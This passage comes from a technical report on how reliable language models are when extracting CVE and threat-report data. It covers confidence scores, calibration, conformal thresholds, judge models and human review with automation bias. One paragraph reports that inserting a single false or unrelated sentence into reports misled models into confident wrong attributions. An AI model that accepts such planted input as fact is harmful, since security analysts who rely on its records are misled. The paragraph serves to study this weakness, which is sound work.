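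The simplest remedy is a list of questions that a person or model answers for every source, such as whether the source names a workaround and whether it excludes any version inside the affected range. Answering the second question would recover 4.1.9 and the patched releases that a model might drop from the Log4Shell record. Each answer needs a supporting passage or an explicit "not stated". A question list can find only the kinds of fact its author thought of, so it suits CVE records better than threat reports, which are much less predictable.

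For threat reports, it can help to go through the source sentence by sentence and check whether each fact is in the record. Any fact that isn't there is either irrelevant or was left out by mistake. The list of actions that CTI2TTP makes at the start serves a similar purpose.

Some gaps in a record exist because the source lacks the information, not because the model omitted it. Chen and colleagues found that expert reviewers consistently complained about thin background on attackers and root causes. If the source lacks that background, an analyst has to look for it elsewhere.

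A second extraction, made without sight of the first, can find missed facts and also give a rough idea of how many remain. The method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count animals. Say that extraction A finds 24 correct facts in a report and extraction B finds 20, with 16 in both lists:

1. A found 16 of B's 20 facts, or 80%.
2. If A finds 80% of all the facts in the report, its 24 facts imply a total of 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30.
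3. The two lists together contain 24 + 20 − 16 = 28 different facts.
4. About two facts are therefore missing from both.

The estimated total is the number of facts in list A times the number in list B, divided by the number that appear in both. Wrong items have to be removed from the lists first, and there has to be a consistent rule for deciding when two differently worded facts are the same. If two of the 16 matches were missed, the estimated total would rise from 30 to 34.

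The second step assumes independence: A must be no more likely to find a fact because B found it. Language models probably violate this assumption badly, because the same facts are easy for all of them. Suppose a report has 20 prominent facts, which each extraction finds 90% of the time, and 20 obscure ones, which each finds 20% of the time:

| Facts | In the report | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
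|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 20 | 18 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Obscure | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 22 | 17 |

The formula gives a total of 22 × 22 ÷ 17, or about 28.5. The two lists contain 27 different facts, so the estimate implies that one or two are missing, when 13 actually are. This case is plausible, since all three models that Vasan's team tested on malware logs missed masquerading. It is safer to treat the result as a minimum. A large estimate of missing facts is evidence of a problem, but a small one is little evidence that the lists are nearly complete.

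Planted facts avoid the independence assumption, because the tester knows which facts the model should find. A team could take copies of 100 old advisories, add a sentence to each about one unaffected release, and count how many of these facts the model records. If it records 83, its recall for facts of that kind is probably between 74% and 89%. The added sentences have to resemble real ones in wording and position, since a model will find an exception in the first paragraph more easily than one in a footnote to a table. The result also applies only to the kind of fact planted. A model that records 83% of version exceptions may do much worse on workarounds, which the team would need to test with another 100 copies.

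## Confidence scores and second opinions from other models

Few teams have time to check every field against its source, so most need a way to choose which fields to accept without review and which to send to a person. They usually give each field a confidence score and accept the fields that score above a threshold. The two measures that matter are coverage, the share of fields accepted, and the error rate among those fields. A stricter threshold normally lowers both.

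Scoring each field separately saves a lot of review time. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) had GPT-5 look for 56 kinds of personal information in documents. It got 97.9% of fields right but only 46% of documents completely right. To fix every error, a reviewer would have to open more than half of the documents but correct only about one field in 50.

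### Where the scores come from

A language model gives each token it writes a probability. *Native Association* (2026), which describes a system that reads the numbers on players' shirts, combines the probabilities of a field's k tokens into a geometric mean:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

A confidence score based on the geometric mean of token probabilities can hide a single doubtful token in a longer value. Suppose a model writes "4.2.7" as five tokens with probabilities of 99%, 100%, 99%, 100% and 40%. The geometric mean is 83%, although the model gave the complete version number only a 39% chance. The lowest token probability, here 40%, is a safer score for version numbers.

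Constrained decoding inflates these probabilities, as it did for "low" in the attack complexity example. The shirt-number system therefore recalculates them without blocking tokens, which adds about 10% to the running time. Suppliers don't reveal token probabilities for some models. Goh and Mueller give Anthropic's models and some reasoning models from OpenAI and Google as examples.

Any model can output a confidence rating in words or numbers, but these ratings tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Another option is to run the extraction several times and count how often each value appears. Using five runs takes five times as much computation and gives only six possible scores.

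Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, compared these methods on fields that GPT-4o had extracted from invoices. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct field has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.744 |
| Classifier trained on token-probability statistics | 0.880 |
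| Classifier trained on 40 signals | 0.928 |

The test had only 267 fields, so small differences mean little. But the gap between 0.705 and 0.880 suggests that token probabilities contain much more information than their average does. Many of the 40 signals measure how readable the scanned page is, and these don't help with an advisory that is already plain text.

One of the other signals would suit security records. Kumar asks the model for the value of each named field, then separately asks it to list any values it finds in the document. If only the direct question produces a value, the model may have made it up to fill the field. Adding this signal raised the AUC from 0.911 to 0.928.

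For threat reports, the best score depends on the kind of item. Qian measured how much more precise the highest-scoring 30% of items were than all the extracted items together:

| Item | Model | Mentions in the report | Stated confidence | Agreement among five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker groups | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +37 points | +4 | +18 |
| | GLM-5.3-Flash | +34 | +32 | +23 |
| CVE identifiers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +8 | +6 | +12 |
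| | GLM-5.3-Flash | +8 | +11 | +13 |
| Techniques | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −3 | +7 | +15 |
| | GLM-5.3-Flash | −6 | +8 | +16 |

Counting mentions works best for groups, because a report usually names its main attacker many times. It fails for techniques because reports describe them without using their official names. Agreement among runs was the only score that gained at least 10 points in every row, but only about a fifth of the highest-scoring CVE identifiers were in the reference.

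### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that 80% of the values with a score of 80% are correct. To measure the mismatch, researchers usually group values into bands by score and find the difference between the average score and the accuracy in each band. The average size of these differences, weighted by the number of values in each band, is called the expected calibration error.

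For CVE identifiers, Qian found an error of 84 to 94 percentage points for stated confidence and 16 to 21 points for agreement among runs. Part of the error for stated confidence is due to the narrow reference, because a model may have been rightly confident that the report mentioned an identifier.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. If a model is right 70% of the time and gives every value a score of 70%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don help a reviewer find the errors. A model that scores correct values at 95% and wrong ones at 90% is badly calibrated but ranks them perfectly. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than a poor ranking. Kumar adjusted the combined score using a separate set of fields, which cut the calibration error from 20 points to 3 and left the AUC almost unchanged.

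A high confidence score is not evidence that the source is true. When Qian inserted one sentence with a false attribution into reports, the models changed at least 43 of 45 confident judgements. That is reasonable for a reader who has only the report. More worryingly, when a sentence mentioned a fake vulnerability and explicitly marked it as unrelated, models still linked it to the attack in up to 12 of the 45 cases. The invented SQLite flaws would probably have produced confident records too.

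### Setting a threshold

Suppose a team has 500 fields with trusted labels, and the model got 75 of them wrong. The team wants an error rate of at most 5% among the fields it accepts:

| Lowest score accepted | Fields accepted | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 4 | 40% | 2.0% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 11 | 60% | 3.7% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 26 | 80% | 6.5% |
| None | 500 | 75 | 100% | 15.0% |

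A threshold of 0.90 looks right, but the team may have been lucky with these 500 fields. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that allow for this. In its basic form, it gives a set of possible values instead of one. For the privileges required, it could work like this:

1. Collect 99 records with trusted labels that the model did not train on. This is the calibration set.
2. Note the probability that the model gave to the correct value in each record.
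3. Find the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. Say it is 15%.
4. For a new record, keep every value to which the model gives at least 15%.
5. If exactly one value remains, accept it. Otherwise, send the field to a person.

If new records resemble the calibration set, step 4 will keep the correct value at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, though step 4 will then keep more values.

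However, the guarantee applies to all records together, not to the accepted ones alone. Out of 1,000 records, up to 100 may lose the correct value in step 4. If the method accepts 600 records and 90 of those losses are among them, 15% of the accepted values are wrong.

Conformal risk control deals with the accepted fields directly. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, describes a common version that picks the lowest threshold for which:

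(1 + wrong fields accepted) ÷ (1 + fields accepted) ≤ target

In the example, 0.90 passes with 12 ÷ 301, or 4.0%, and 0.80 fails with 27 ÷ 401, or 6.7%. This rule keeps the error rate within the target on average, but any one team may still exceed it.

For a stronger guarantee, the team can start from the strictest threshold and calculate the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were 5%. That chance is 2.6% for at most 4 errors in 200 fields and 18% for at most 11 in 300. A team that accepts a 10% risk of missing its target would have to stop at the 0.95 threshold, which would reduce its coverage from 60% to 40%.

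Gurram tested both kinds of rule on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. Only 49% of the fields were correct, and the target was an error rate of 10%. Each row averages 40 random splits of the receipts into calibration and test sets:

| Guarantee | Coverage | Error rate | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target met on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| Target met with 90% probability, treating fields as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
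| The same, corrected for related fields | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Target met with 90% probability, treating only receipts as independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Fields from one receipt tend to be wrong together, so 1,000 fields provide about as much evidence as 500 independent ones. Mistakes in CVSS vectors also cluster. A team should therefore judge the size of its calibration set by the number of records, not fields. It should also use different records to train the score and to choose the threshold. When Gurram used the same fields for both, the error rate rose to 12.7%, above the 10% target.

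The error rates in the table may be too high, because the automatic labels marked many correct values as wrong. Three people checked 149 accepted fields from a similar version of the first method and found only two errors.

One threshold may not suit every type of field. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), which describes a system for financial documents, sets a separate limit on the error rate for each type. Gurram found that this helps when the score is weak. With a stronger, trained score, including the field type in the score and using a single threshold worked better, giving 32.6% coverage instead of 25.0%.

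No score can get around a model's overall error rate. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that any method must hold back:

(overall error rate − target) ÷ (1 − target)

The fine-tuned Stanford model got 30.1% of severity bands wrong. To lower the error rate among accepted records to 10%, a team would have to hold back at least 22% of all records, even with a confidence score that perfectly separated wrong records from correct ones.

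The formula also shows a mistake in Kumar's headline result of 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage. The model got 26.7% of the fields wrong, so even a perfect ranking could reach only 91.6% accuracy at that coverage. Reaching 99.1% would require holding back at least 26% of them. Kumar's abstract gives 99.1% as the accuracy of the "top confidence band", which probably covers less than 80% of the fields.

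### When new records are different

All of these guarantees fail if new records don't resemble the calibration set. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 runs, and 14 of them missed the 10% target. A monitoring method that was given the correct answer for every case, including those it held back, never missed the target, but labelling every case would leave little reason to automate the work.

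CVE records change from year to year, and the Stanford model was much less accurate on records from 2024 than on held-out records from its training years. A confidence threshold based on the earlier records would probably have let through too many errors.

Because of NIST's policy change, new NVD labels now come mostly from high-priority records, while models are most needed for the unscheduled ones. A team that fills in unscheduled records should label a sample of them itself and calibrate on it.

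### What agreement between systems shows

A second system can provide another kind of confidence score. If two systems give the same answer, the pipeline accepts it, and if they disagree, a person looks at the record. Dixit and colleagues published figures that help to test this idea. They compared the severity bands from their fine-tuned language model with those from a word-count classifier:

| Result | Share of records |
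|---|---|
| Both right | 61.3% |
| Only the language model right | 8.6% |
| Only the word-count classifier right | 5.9% |
| Neither right | 24.2% |

Disagreement flags every record in the middle two rows, 14.5% of the total. It flags a record in the last row only if the two systems made different mistakes. The published table doesn't show how often they did, but the possible results are easy to work out:

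| Share of double failures with the same wrong answer | Records accepted | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.3% | 0% |
| 50% | 73.4% | 16.5% |
| 75% | 79.5% | 22.8% |
| 100% | 85.5% | 28.3% |

The language model alone has an error rate of 30.1%, so in the worst case the second system barely helps. The true result is probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top, because there are only four severity bands and both systems gave a score of 9.8 to far more records than the NVD did (20.0% and 17.7%, compared with 10.5%).

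At least one system was right on 75.8% of records, which Dixit and her co-authors call an upper bound. They did not build a combined system. To reach that accuracy, a combined system would have to choose correctly every time the systems disagreed, which would require knowing the answer. Choosing at random would give 68.6%, and always trusting the language model gives its usual 69.9%. A rule that chose correctly in 80% of the disagreements would reach 72.9%.

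An "at least one is right" figure can be high even when none of the models can judge severity. If four programs ignored the description and one always answered "low", one "medium", one "high" and one "critical", at least one of them would be right about every flaw.

Adding more language models doesn't help much if they fail on the same records. Jafarikhah and colleagues report that all six of their models were wrong about availability on 28.7% of records. If the models' mistakes were independent, this would happen on only 0.4% of records.

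It isn't entirely clear what the 28.7% is a share of. The equivalent figure for attack complexity, 17.9%, can't be a share of all records because GPT-5 got attack complexity wrong on only 15.3% of them. The researchers may have counted only records that at least one model got wrong. Even then, all six models would have been wrong about availability on at least 14% of all records.

The researchers also trained conventional classifiers to combine the six models' answers, using features such as how many models agreed. The best combination for each rating averaged 79.5%, compared with 78.6% for GPT-5 alone. Scope improved by 3.1 points and attack vector by 1.0, and the other six ratings each improved by less than a point.

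The most likely reason is that all the models read the same short description. If the description doesn't mention whether an attacker needs an account, the models will tend to make the same assumption. A second model can catch a misreading by the first, but finding missing information requires a different source, such as the advisory or the code.

### Three models review CISA's weakness types

Agreement between models may be more useful for finding errors in existing records. CyberSecAI's *CISA Vulnrichment* describes a review of about 1,800 weakness types that CISA had assigned. The author gave each description and assigned type to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, and asked whether they agreed with the assignment. The author checked the cases where all three disagreed with CISA and found that more than 75% of those assignments were wrong. CISA corrected the first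 three that the author reported.

One common error came from the word "leak". CISA had labelled several flaws as exposure of sensitive information when the program was only failing to release memory or other resources.

Running all the assignments through GPT-4o cost about $2, so this is a cheap way to find likely errors. But the author did not examine assignments that only two models flagged, and the review doesn't estimate how many errors all three missed. The person checking the flagged assignments also knew that the models had flagged them, which may have made agreement more likely.

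The models were less reliable at explaining their objections. In a sample of 30 answers, Gemini invented three names for weakness types. One was "Improper Handling of Chroot Environments", which it gave to CWE-247, a withdrawn entry about DNS lookups. A registry lookup that compares names as well as numbers would catch these errors.

### Models as judges

A judge model reads the source and the finished record and scores each field. Goh and Mueller found that asking a judge about one field at a time detected errors better than asking for all the scores at once, but a record with 50 fields then needs 50 calls. Their method, CONSTRUCT, makes five calls with different instructions and averages the scores. It detected errors better than either approach. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini even when the answers came from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, so a cheaper model can help check a stronger one. Both authors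 work for Cleanlab, which sells this kind of scoring, so an independent test would be useful.

CONSTRUCT calculates one of its scores for the whole record as the harmonic mean of the field scores, because a single wrong field makes the record wrong. A harmonic mean is less likely than an ordinary average to hide one low score among several high ones. If seven CVSS ratings score 0.95 and one scores 0.20, the ordinary average is 0.86, but the harmonic mean is 0.65.

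A judge model also makes mistakes, so people have to compare its scores with their own. Kandalam and colleagues did this for OmniVul, their collection of questions and answers about Linux vulnerabilities. A model wrote the reference answers from advisories, patches and developer discussions, and the judge scored most of them claim by claim, on the same 1-to-5 scale as in the main test.

Two experts spent about 50 hours each checking the answers for 100 vulnerabilities. Their agreement with each other was 0.91 on a measure similar to kappa. The researchers then used conformal prediction to estimate how far the judge's scores might be from human ones:

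1. For each of the 23 questions, take the difference between the judge's score and the human score on the 100 vulnerabilities.
2. Find the difference that 90% of cases do not exceed.
3. Use it as the margin of error for the judge's scores on new vulnerabilities.

They applied this to 200 more vulnerabilities. Most average scores were close to 5, with narrow margins. The main exception was patch code, where some answers contained incomplete or irrelevant fragments.

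The narrow margins are limited evidence of the judge's accuracy, because when nearly every answer deserves a 5, a judge that always gave a 5 would also match the experts most of the time. The judge may also be less accurate on the other 200 vulnerabilities, which the researchers chose at random from the 2,000 they had prepared, because the experts' 100 came from records with plenty of background information.

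The margins also don't apply to OmniVul's scores for the five models it tests. A different judge produced those scores by comparing the models' answers with the reference answers. Many of the models' answers were much worse than the ones the experts had checked, so calibrating that judge would require humans to score a sample of the models' answers.

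## Human review, release and later correction

A system can use confidence scores to send the riskiest fields to a human reviewer, but the reviewer still has to find the errors. How many they find depends on what they can see, how much they have to read, and whether the model's answer is already on the screen.

### What a reviewer sees and decides

In the PaperQueue example, a model rated the privileges required as "none" although the advisory mentioned "any logged-in user". A reviewer who sees only the CVSS vector has little reason to question this, since "none" is the most common rating. If the quotation appears beside the rating, the reviewer can spot the error in seconds.

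*Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* applies this idea to bug reports, giving assessors the screenshots and code behind each automated severity judgement. Two annotators rated how faithfully the model had described 50 screenshots and 50 code snippets, and the ratings were good overall. In one failure, the model described a calculator program as a hex editor. Researchers often open the calculator to prove that they can run code on another computer, so a reviewer who read only the model's description could have missed proof that was obvious in the screenshot.

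For each field, the reviewer can accept the value, correct it, or decide that the source doesn't settle it. The form needs a button for the third option, or reviewers will have to guess, as models do when a form has no way to record missing information.

Reviewers can also make a record worse. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) studies people who write data from a source with a model's help, and counts both following incorrect advice and not following correct advice as failures. A team that only counts corrections will mistake some rejections of correct advice for good work.

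Omissions, such as the missing sentence about version 4.1.9, leave nothing on the review screen to check, so the reviewer will notice them only by reading the whole advisory, preferably before opening the record.

### Every record, flagged fields or a random sample

Suppose a model fills in 10,000 fields and gets 1,000 of them wrong. A confidence score flags 2,000 fields, which contain 700 of the errors. The reviewer catches 80% of the errors in whatever they read:

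| Review | Fields read | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every field | 10,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Flagged fields | 2,000 | 560 | 440 |
| Random sample of all fields | 300 | 24 | 976 |
| Flagged fields, plus a random sample of the rest | 2,300 | 569 | 431 |

Reading every field corrects 240 more errors than reading only the flagged fields, but the reviewer has to read 8,000 more fields. The real gain would probably be smaller because about 96% of the unflagged values are right, and a reviewer who keeps seeing correct values may stop looking closely.

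Reviewing a random sample corrects very few errors, but it gives an estimate of how many remain in the fields nobody reads. In the last row, the reviewer would find about 9 errors in the 300 unflagged fields, or 3%. Because the reviewer misses 20% of errors, the estimated error rate is 3.75% (3% ÷ 0.8). Across all 8,000 unflagged fields, that comes to 300 errors, which is the actual number of unflagged errors.

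A team that finds no errors in a random sample of 300 records can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, because if 1% of all records were wrong, the chance that all 300 were correct would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the sample size approximates this upper limit, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 records with no errors.

This assumes that the reviewer misses nothing. If they catch only 70% of errors, the limits rise:

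| Errors found in 300 records | Upper limit, reviewer catches all | Upper limit, reviewer catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 3.7% |

A team can estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch by planting known errors in the review queue, then removing any that remain before release. If a reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%.

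An overall limit can also hide a high error rate in a small group of records. If industrial devices make up 2% of the records, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. A model that gets a fifth of such records wrong would still have a 26% chance of getting all six right. A team that cares about those devices should sample them separately.

The NVD has used sampling to decide how far to trust CNAs. *How We Assess Acceptance Levels* explains that the NVD compares its analysts' choices with those in a CNA's last 40 relevant records, which amounts to 320 ratings for CVSS 3.1. A CNA that matches at least 70% of them becomes a "Contributor", and one that matches at least 95% becomes a "Provider". According to *Understanding Acceptance Levels*, a Provider's data go straight into the NVD's feeds, and analysts audit at least one submission in ten.

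The comparison covers each rating separately. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Rapid7, Inc. as of 06/30/2026* (2026) lists 223 matches out of 320 for the security company Rapid7, one match short of the 70% mark. It also gives a reason for each change.

A similar scheme would suit a model, with analysts reviewing every record at first and fewer as its answers prove reliable. But the 95% threshold is more lenient than it sounds. It allows 16 mismatches, and if each fell in a different record, 40% of the vectors would differ from the NVD's. Light audits are also slow to detect a sudden decline. If errors began to appear in a fifth of a source's records and analysts checked a random tenth of all its submissions, they would reach the first bad record after an average of 50 submissions.

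The NVD emails CNAs their comparison results and gives those that fall short 30 days before it may lower their level. It has suspended these demotions because of enrichment delays. A security team that adopted the scheme for a model would need to remain able to demote the model, especially when the team is busy.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have the information to reject it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of models that audit code, describes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving an inflated severity rating. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

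No published experiment seems to have tested automation bias in people reviewing CVE records that a model drafted. The design of *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) comes close. In this trial, 167 external security analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

| Group | Analysts | Order of emails | AI verdicts |
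|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | None |
| Blind | 59 | Based on the AI's verdicts | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | Based on the AI's verdicts | Shown, with a short reason and accuracy information |

Comparing the control and blind groups measures the effect of sorting the queue. Comparing the blind and aware groups measures the effect of seeing the verdicts. A team could test its own review screen in the same way, using CVE records instead of emails.

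The product in the trial normally closes every email it judges harmless, so analysts never see the malicious ones it missed. Reviewers who check only flagged fields likewise never see errors in the unflagged ones. In the trial, the aware group also checked the emails that the product had judged harmless. However, only 11 of the 93 emails in the collection were malicious, and a typical queue had about three of them, so there were few chances to observe how analysts react to a missed threat.

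The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised trial outside security that is closer to the daily work of correcting a model's data. In the trial, 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably.

Given the finding about effort, more errors will get through if a reviewer can accept a vector with one click but has to write a paragraph to change it. Recording a reason for each change, as the NVD does, is valuable but makes changes more work. A short menu of reasons would reduce that effort.

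Experienced vulnerability analysts are probably less prone to automation bias than most of the experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find it in experts working in their own field found much weaker evidence.

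In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public did an identification task with advice from an AI system. When the advice was wrong on an easy case, the cadets' odds of following it were about 61% lower than the public's, after allowing for differences such as age and performance in practice rounds. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 19% to 81%. Participants' attitudes to AI made no clear difference, unlike in the annotation trial.

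Medical research offers more evidence about professionals, but most of it concerns diagnosis rather than data extraction. *Trusting the Tool* cites a systematic review which found that wrong advice from clinical software leads to errors of commission, and that the effect depends on how the software presents the advice and how much effort people put into checking it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, cites earlier work in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change their first diagnosis when the software disagreed. It also reports that time pressure increased reliance on automation in some studies and reduced it in others.

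These results seem most relevant to record fields that need judgement. A physician rating an image and an analyst rating attack complexity both weigh incomplete evidence. An analyst checking a version number only has to compare it with the advisory, so automation bias should cause fewer errors there.

The same distinction may account for when explanations help. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Reviewers can easily check a rating against a quoted sentence from the advisory, but a fluent paragraph of the model's reasoning may only make a wrong rating more persuasive.

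### Judging before seeing the draft

One remedy is to ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the model's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. However, it takes longer, because reviewers have to do the work from the beginning.

In the NVD's traditional process, the second analyst sees the first one's finished entry. This review can catch slips and enforce common rules, but it doesn't show how often the two analysts would have agreed if they had worked independently.

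A team that uses models can combine the two approaches by having reviewers correct drafts for most records and rate a random sample without seeing the draft. If reviewers who see the draft change 5% of the ratings for privileges required, while blind reviewers choose a different rating in 15% of cases, the gap would suggest that the draft is influencing people. It wouldn't show that the model is wrong 15% of the time, because experts also disagree with each other. A third person, who sees both answers without knowing which came from the model, could settle the differences.

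Blind judgement makes the most sense for fields like Scope and Privileges Required. Retyping a link or version number adds work and can introduce typos.

### A working system at Siemens Healthineers

*CVE-LLM* (Ghosh, von Stockhausen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a model and human reviewers working together. Siemens Healthineers has to work out whether flaws in other companies' software affect the medical devices it makes. Its roughly 1,700 products require around 1.7 million evaluations a month. Experts averaged 194 seconds per evaluation, so doing them all by hand would take about 92,000 hours a month, or the working time of more than 500 people.

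The company trained a small open model, MPT-7B, on vulnerability descriptions and past evaluations by its experts. For each vulnerability and product, the model drafts five outputs: whether the vulnerability affects the product, the reason if it doesn't, an adjusted CVSS vector, a comment for staff and a comment for customers. Simple rules then correct obvious mistakes. Experts can copy the draft into the company's system and revise it, starting with cases where the model classifies the product as affected.

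This table compares the model's results on held-out evaluations with those on 10,000 evaluations after release. The first three rows are F1 scores, and the last two measure how closely the wording of a comment matched the expert's:

| Output | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Affected or not | 94% | 86% |
| Reason, if not affected | 92% | 95% |
| Adjusted CVSS vector | 98% | 98% |
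| Comment for staff | 79% | 73% |
| Comment for customers | 89% | 79% |

The model's score for deciding whether a product is affected fell by eight points on new products and flaws. The true drop may be larger, because the experts could see the model's answer and use it to fill in the form, so any wrong answer they accepted would count as correct.

Reviewing the "affected" cases first makes sense if the aim is to start repairs quickly, but it gives less attention to the more dangerous mistake. If the model wrongly labels a hospital scanner "not affected" by a flaw, nobody will look for a fix. Checking a random sample of the "not affected" cases would show how often this happens.

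The comments also had errors that a busy reviewer could overlook. Models left out or invented affected versions, recommended updates and product names. One automatic rule may also hide a warning sign. If the model gives a reason that isn't on the permitted list, the software replaces it with "Other", so the reviewer sees a permitted value.

Ghosh and colleagues report that the model takes about one second per evaluation and estimate that it is 50 to 100 times faster than an expert. That estimate compares the model's drafting time with the expert's total time. The actual saving depends on how long the expert spends checking the draft, which could be most of the original time for a difficult case. Half of the experts' evaluations took under 58 seconds, so there is little time to save on those.

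The experts' corrections go into the next round of training. This should help the model learn, but an error that a reviewer accepts becomes an example for it to copy. The company could detect this by keeping a set of blind judgements out of the training data.

### What the July forum reported

The CVE Program's forum in July 2026 drew more than 700 registrations from 70 countries, and organisers polled hundreds of participants on how AI had affected their work. Almost half were involved in receiving and validating reports, and 44% in assigning or publishing CVEs.

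Many participants wrote that AI had made drafting descriptions and enriching records faster. It also helped with translating reports, reproducing flaws and writing advisories. But incoming reports had increased so much, by ten times or more for some teams, that teams often still had a backlog. Researchers were generally more positive about automation, while open-source maintainers tended to report little reduction in manual work.

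Participants said they distrusted CVSS scores written by AI. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that automated triage can fail without any clear sign, which is a reason to sample the cases that look fine.

The poll collected impressions from people who chose to attend, and the organisers treated it as a trial for a broader survey. It didn't measure how much time AI saves on a record or how accurate the resulting record is.

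In a talk at the forum, Chris Nims of Capital One discussed AI-written fixes for vulnerable code. People still reviewed the fixes, but about 80% needed no changes. A similar acceptance rate for CVE records would be weaker evidence that they were correct, because a team can't test a scope rating the way it can test a code fix.

### How much of the NVD to automate

*Shaping the NVD for the Future*, NIST's post about its August 2026 request for comment, describes V-etalon, an AI tool that NIST is building to help enrich vulnerability information. At the time, NIST had not released the tool but planned to do so on GitHub, and it hoped the tool would become a basis for evaluating vulnerability data. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) advertised a talk on 17 September about an AI agent workflow for the NVD, including the problems NIST had met and some early results. NIST does not appear to have published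 those results in writing, so users have no accuracy figures for judging the workflow.

The request for comment contained 30 questions. According to TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*, the questions covered which work AI can do, which should stay under human review, and how people could audit the results. Comments were due by 13 October.

Some respondents wanted NIST to address more than enrichment. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded for the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute with *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*. They argue that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional vulnerability management and propose four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), from the disclosure advocates at disclose.io, urges NIST to make vulnerability disclosure part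 of its plans. Better disclosure could improve the sources that models and analysts read, and review at the end cannot replace good sources.

Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Poireault that he would not yet trust AI to repair vulnerabilities in critical systems without a person involved, though he thought it might be suitable in test environments. He was discussing repairs, which can stop a system at once if they are bad. A bad record does harm through how people and programs use it, so the case for review is strongest where software acts on a record automatically.

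In *Leave AI Slop out of CVE; Humans Make Mistakes Just Fine*, Jericho wants to keep AI out of CVE for the foreseeable future, although he accepts that a few groups use it well to find vulnerabilities. His main evidence is a series of social media posts in which companies' automated accounts gave wrong or invented CVE identifiers. One post announced a serious flaw in Apache's web server under a false identifier, and another got both the identifier and the vendor wrong. He also points out that ordinary scripts can already copy and reformat CVE data.

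The examples are good evidence against publishing a model's output unchecked, but weaker evidence against using one for drafts that people review. A registry lookup would have caught the invented identifiers. He is right that scripts are better for copying, but they can't easily turn an advisory's prose into a CVSS vector. His most troubling observation is that the companies didn't answer when he reported the errors. A publisher that has automated its writing still needs someone who can correct errors.

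### Correcting a published record

No single organisation can correct every copy of a CVE record:

| Data | Who can correct them |
|---|---|
| The original description, affected versions and CNA's score | The CNA |
| CISA's added ratings | CISA |
| CPE names and scores that the NVD added | NIST |
| A copy or summary on another website | That website's operator |

Suppose Larkfield publishes a record that lists PaperQueue versions before 4.2.6 as affected, when it should list versions before 4.2.7. The NVD copies the record, and scanners miss vulnerable computers running version 4.2.6. Larkfield corrects the range a week later. Scanners that download the corrected record will find these computers on their next run. But a customer who closed the case during that week may not reopen it, and a website that saved an AI summary may keep displaying the old range.

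*AI Summaries of Rejected CVEs*, by Open WebUI, shows that withdrawing a whole record is even harder. Open WebUI makes an interface for language models, and some of the withdrawn CVEs were about its own software. When a CNA rejects a CVE, a rejection notice replaces the description, but other databases often keep the title, severity score, product name and weakness type. A model that summarises all of these fields will tend to describe the CVE as if it were still valid, because only one sentence in its input says that it was rejected.

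On 30 October 2026, the BaseFortify website's page for CVE-2024-7959 had a "Rejected" badge, but it also had a CVSS score of 7.7 and an AI-written summary of how attackers could exploit the flaw. In August, Open WebUI found another case on Vulners, a vulnerability database. Generated text there advised readers to upgrade to a patched version, which did not exist because there had been no flaw to fix.

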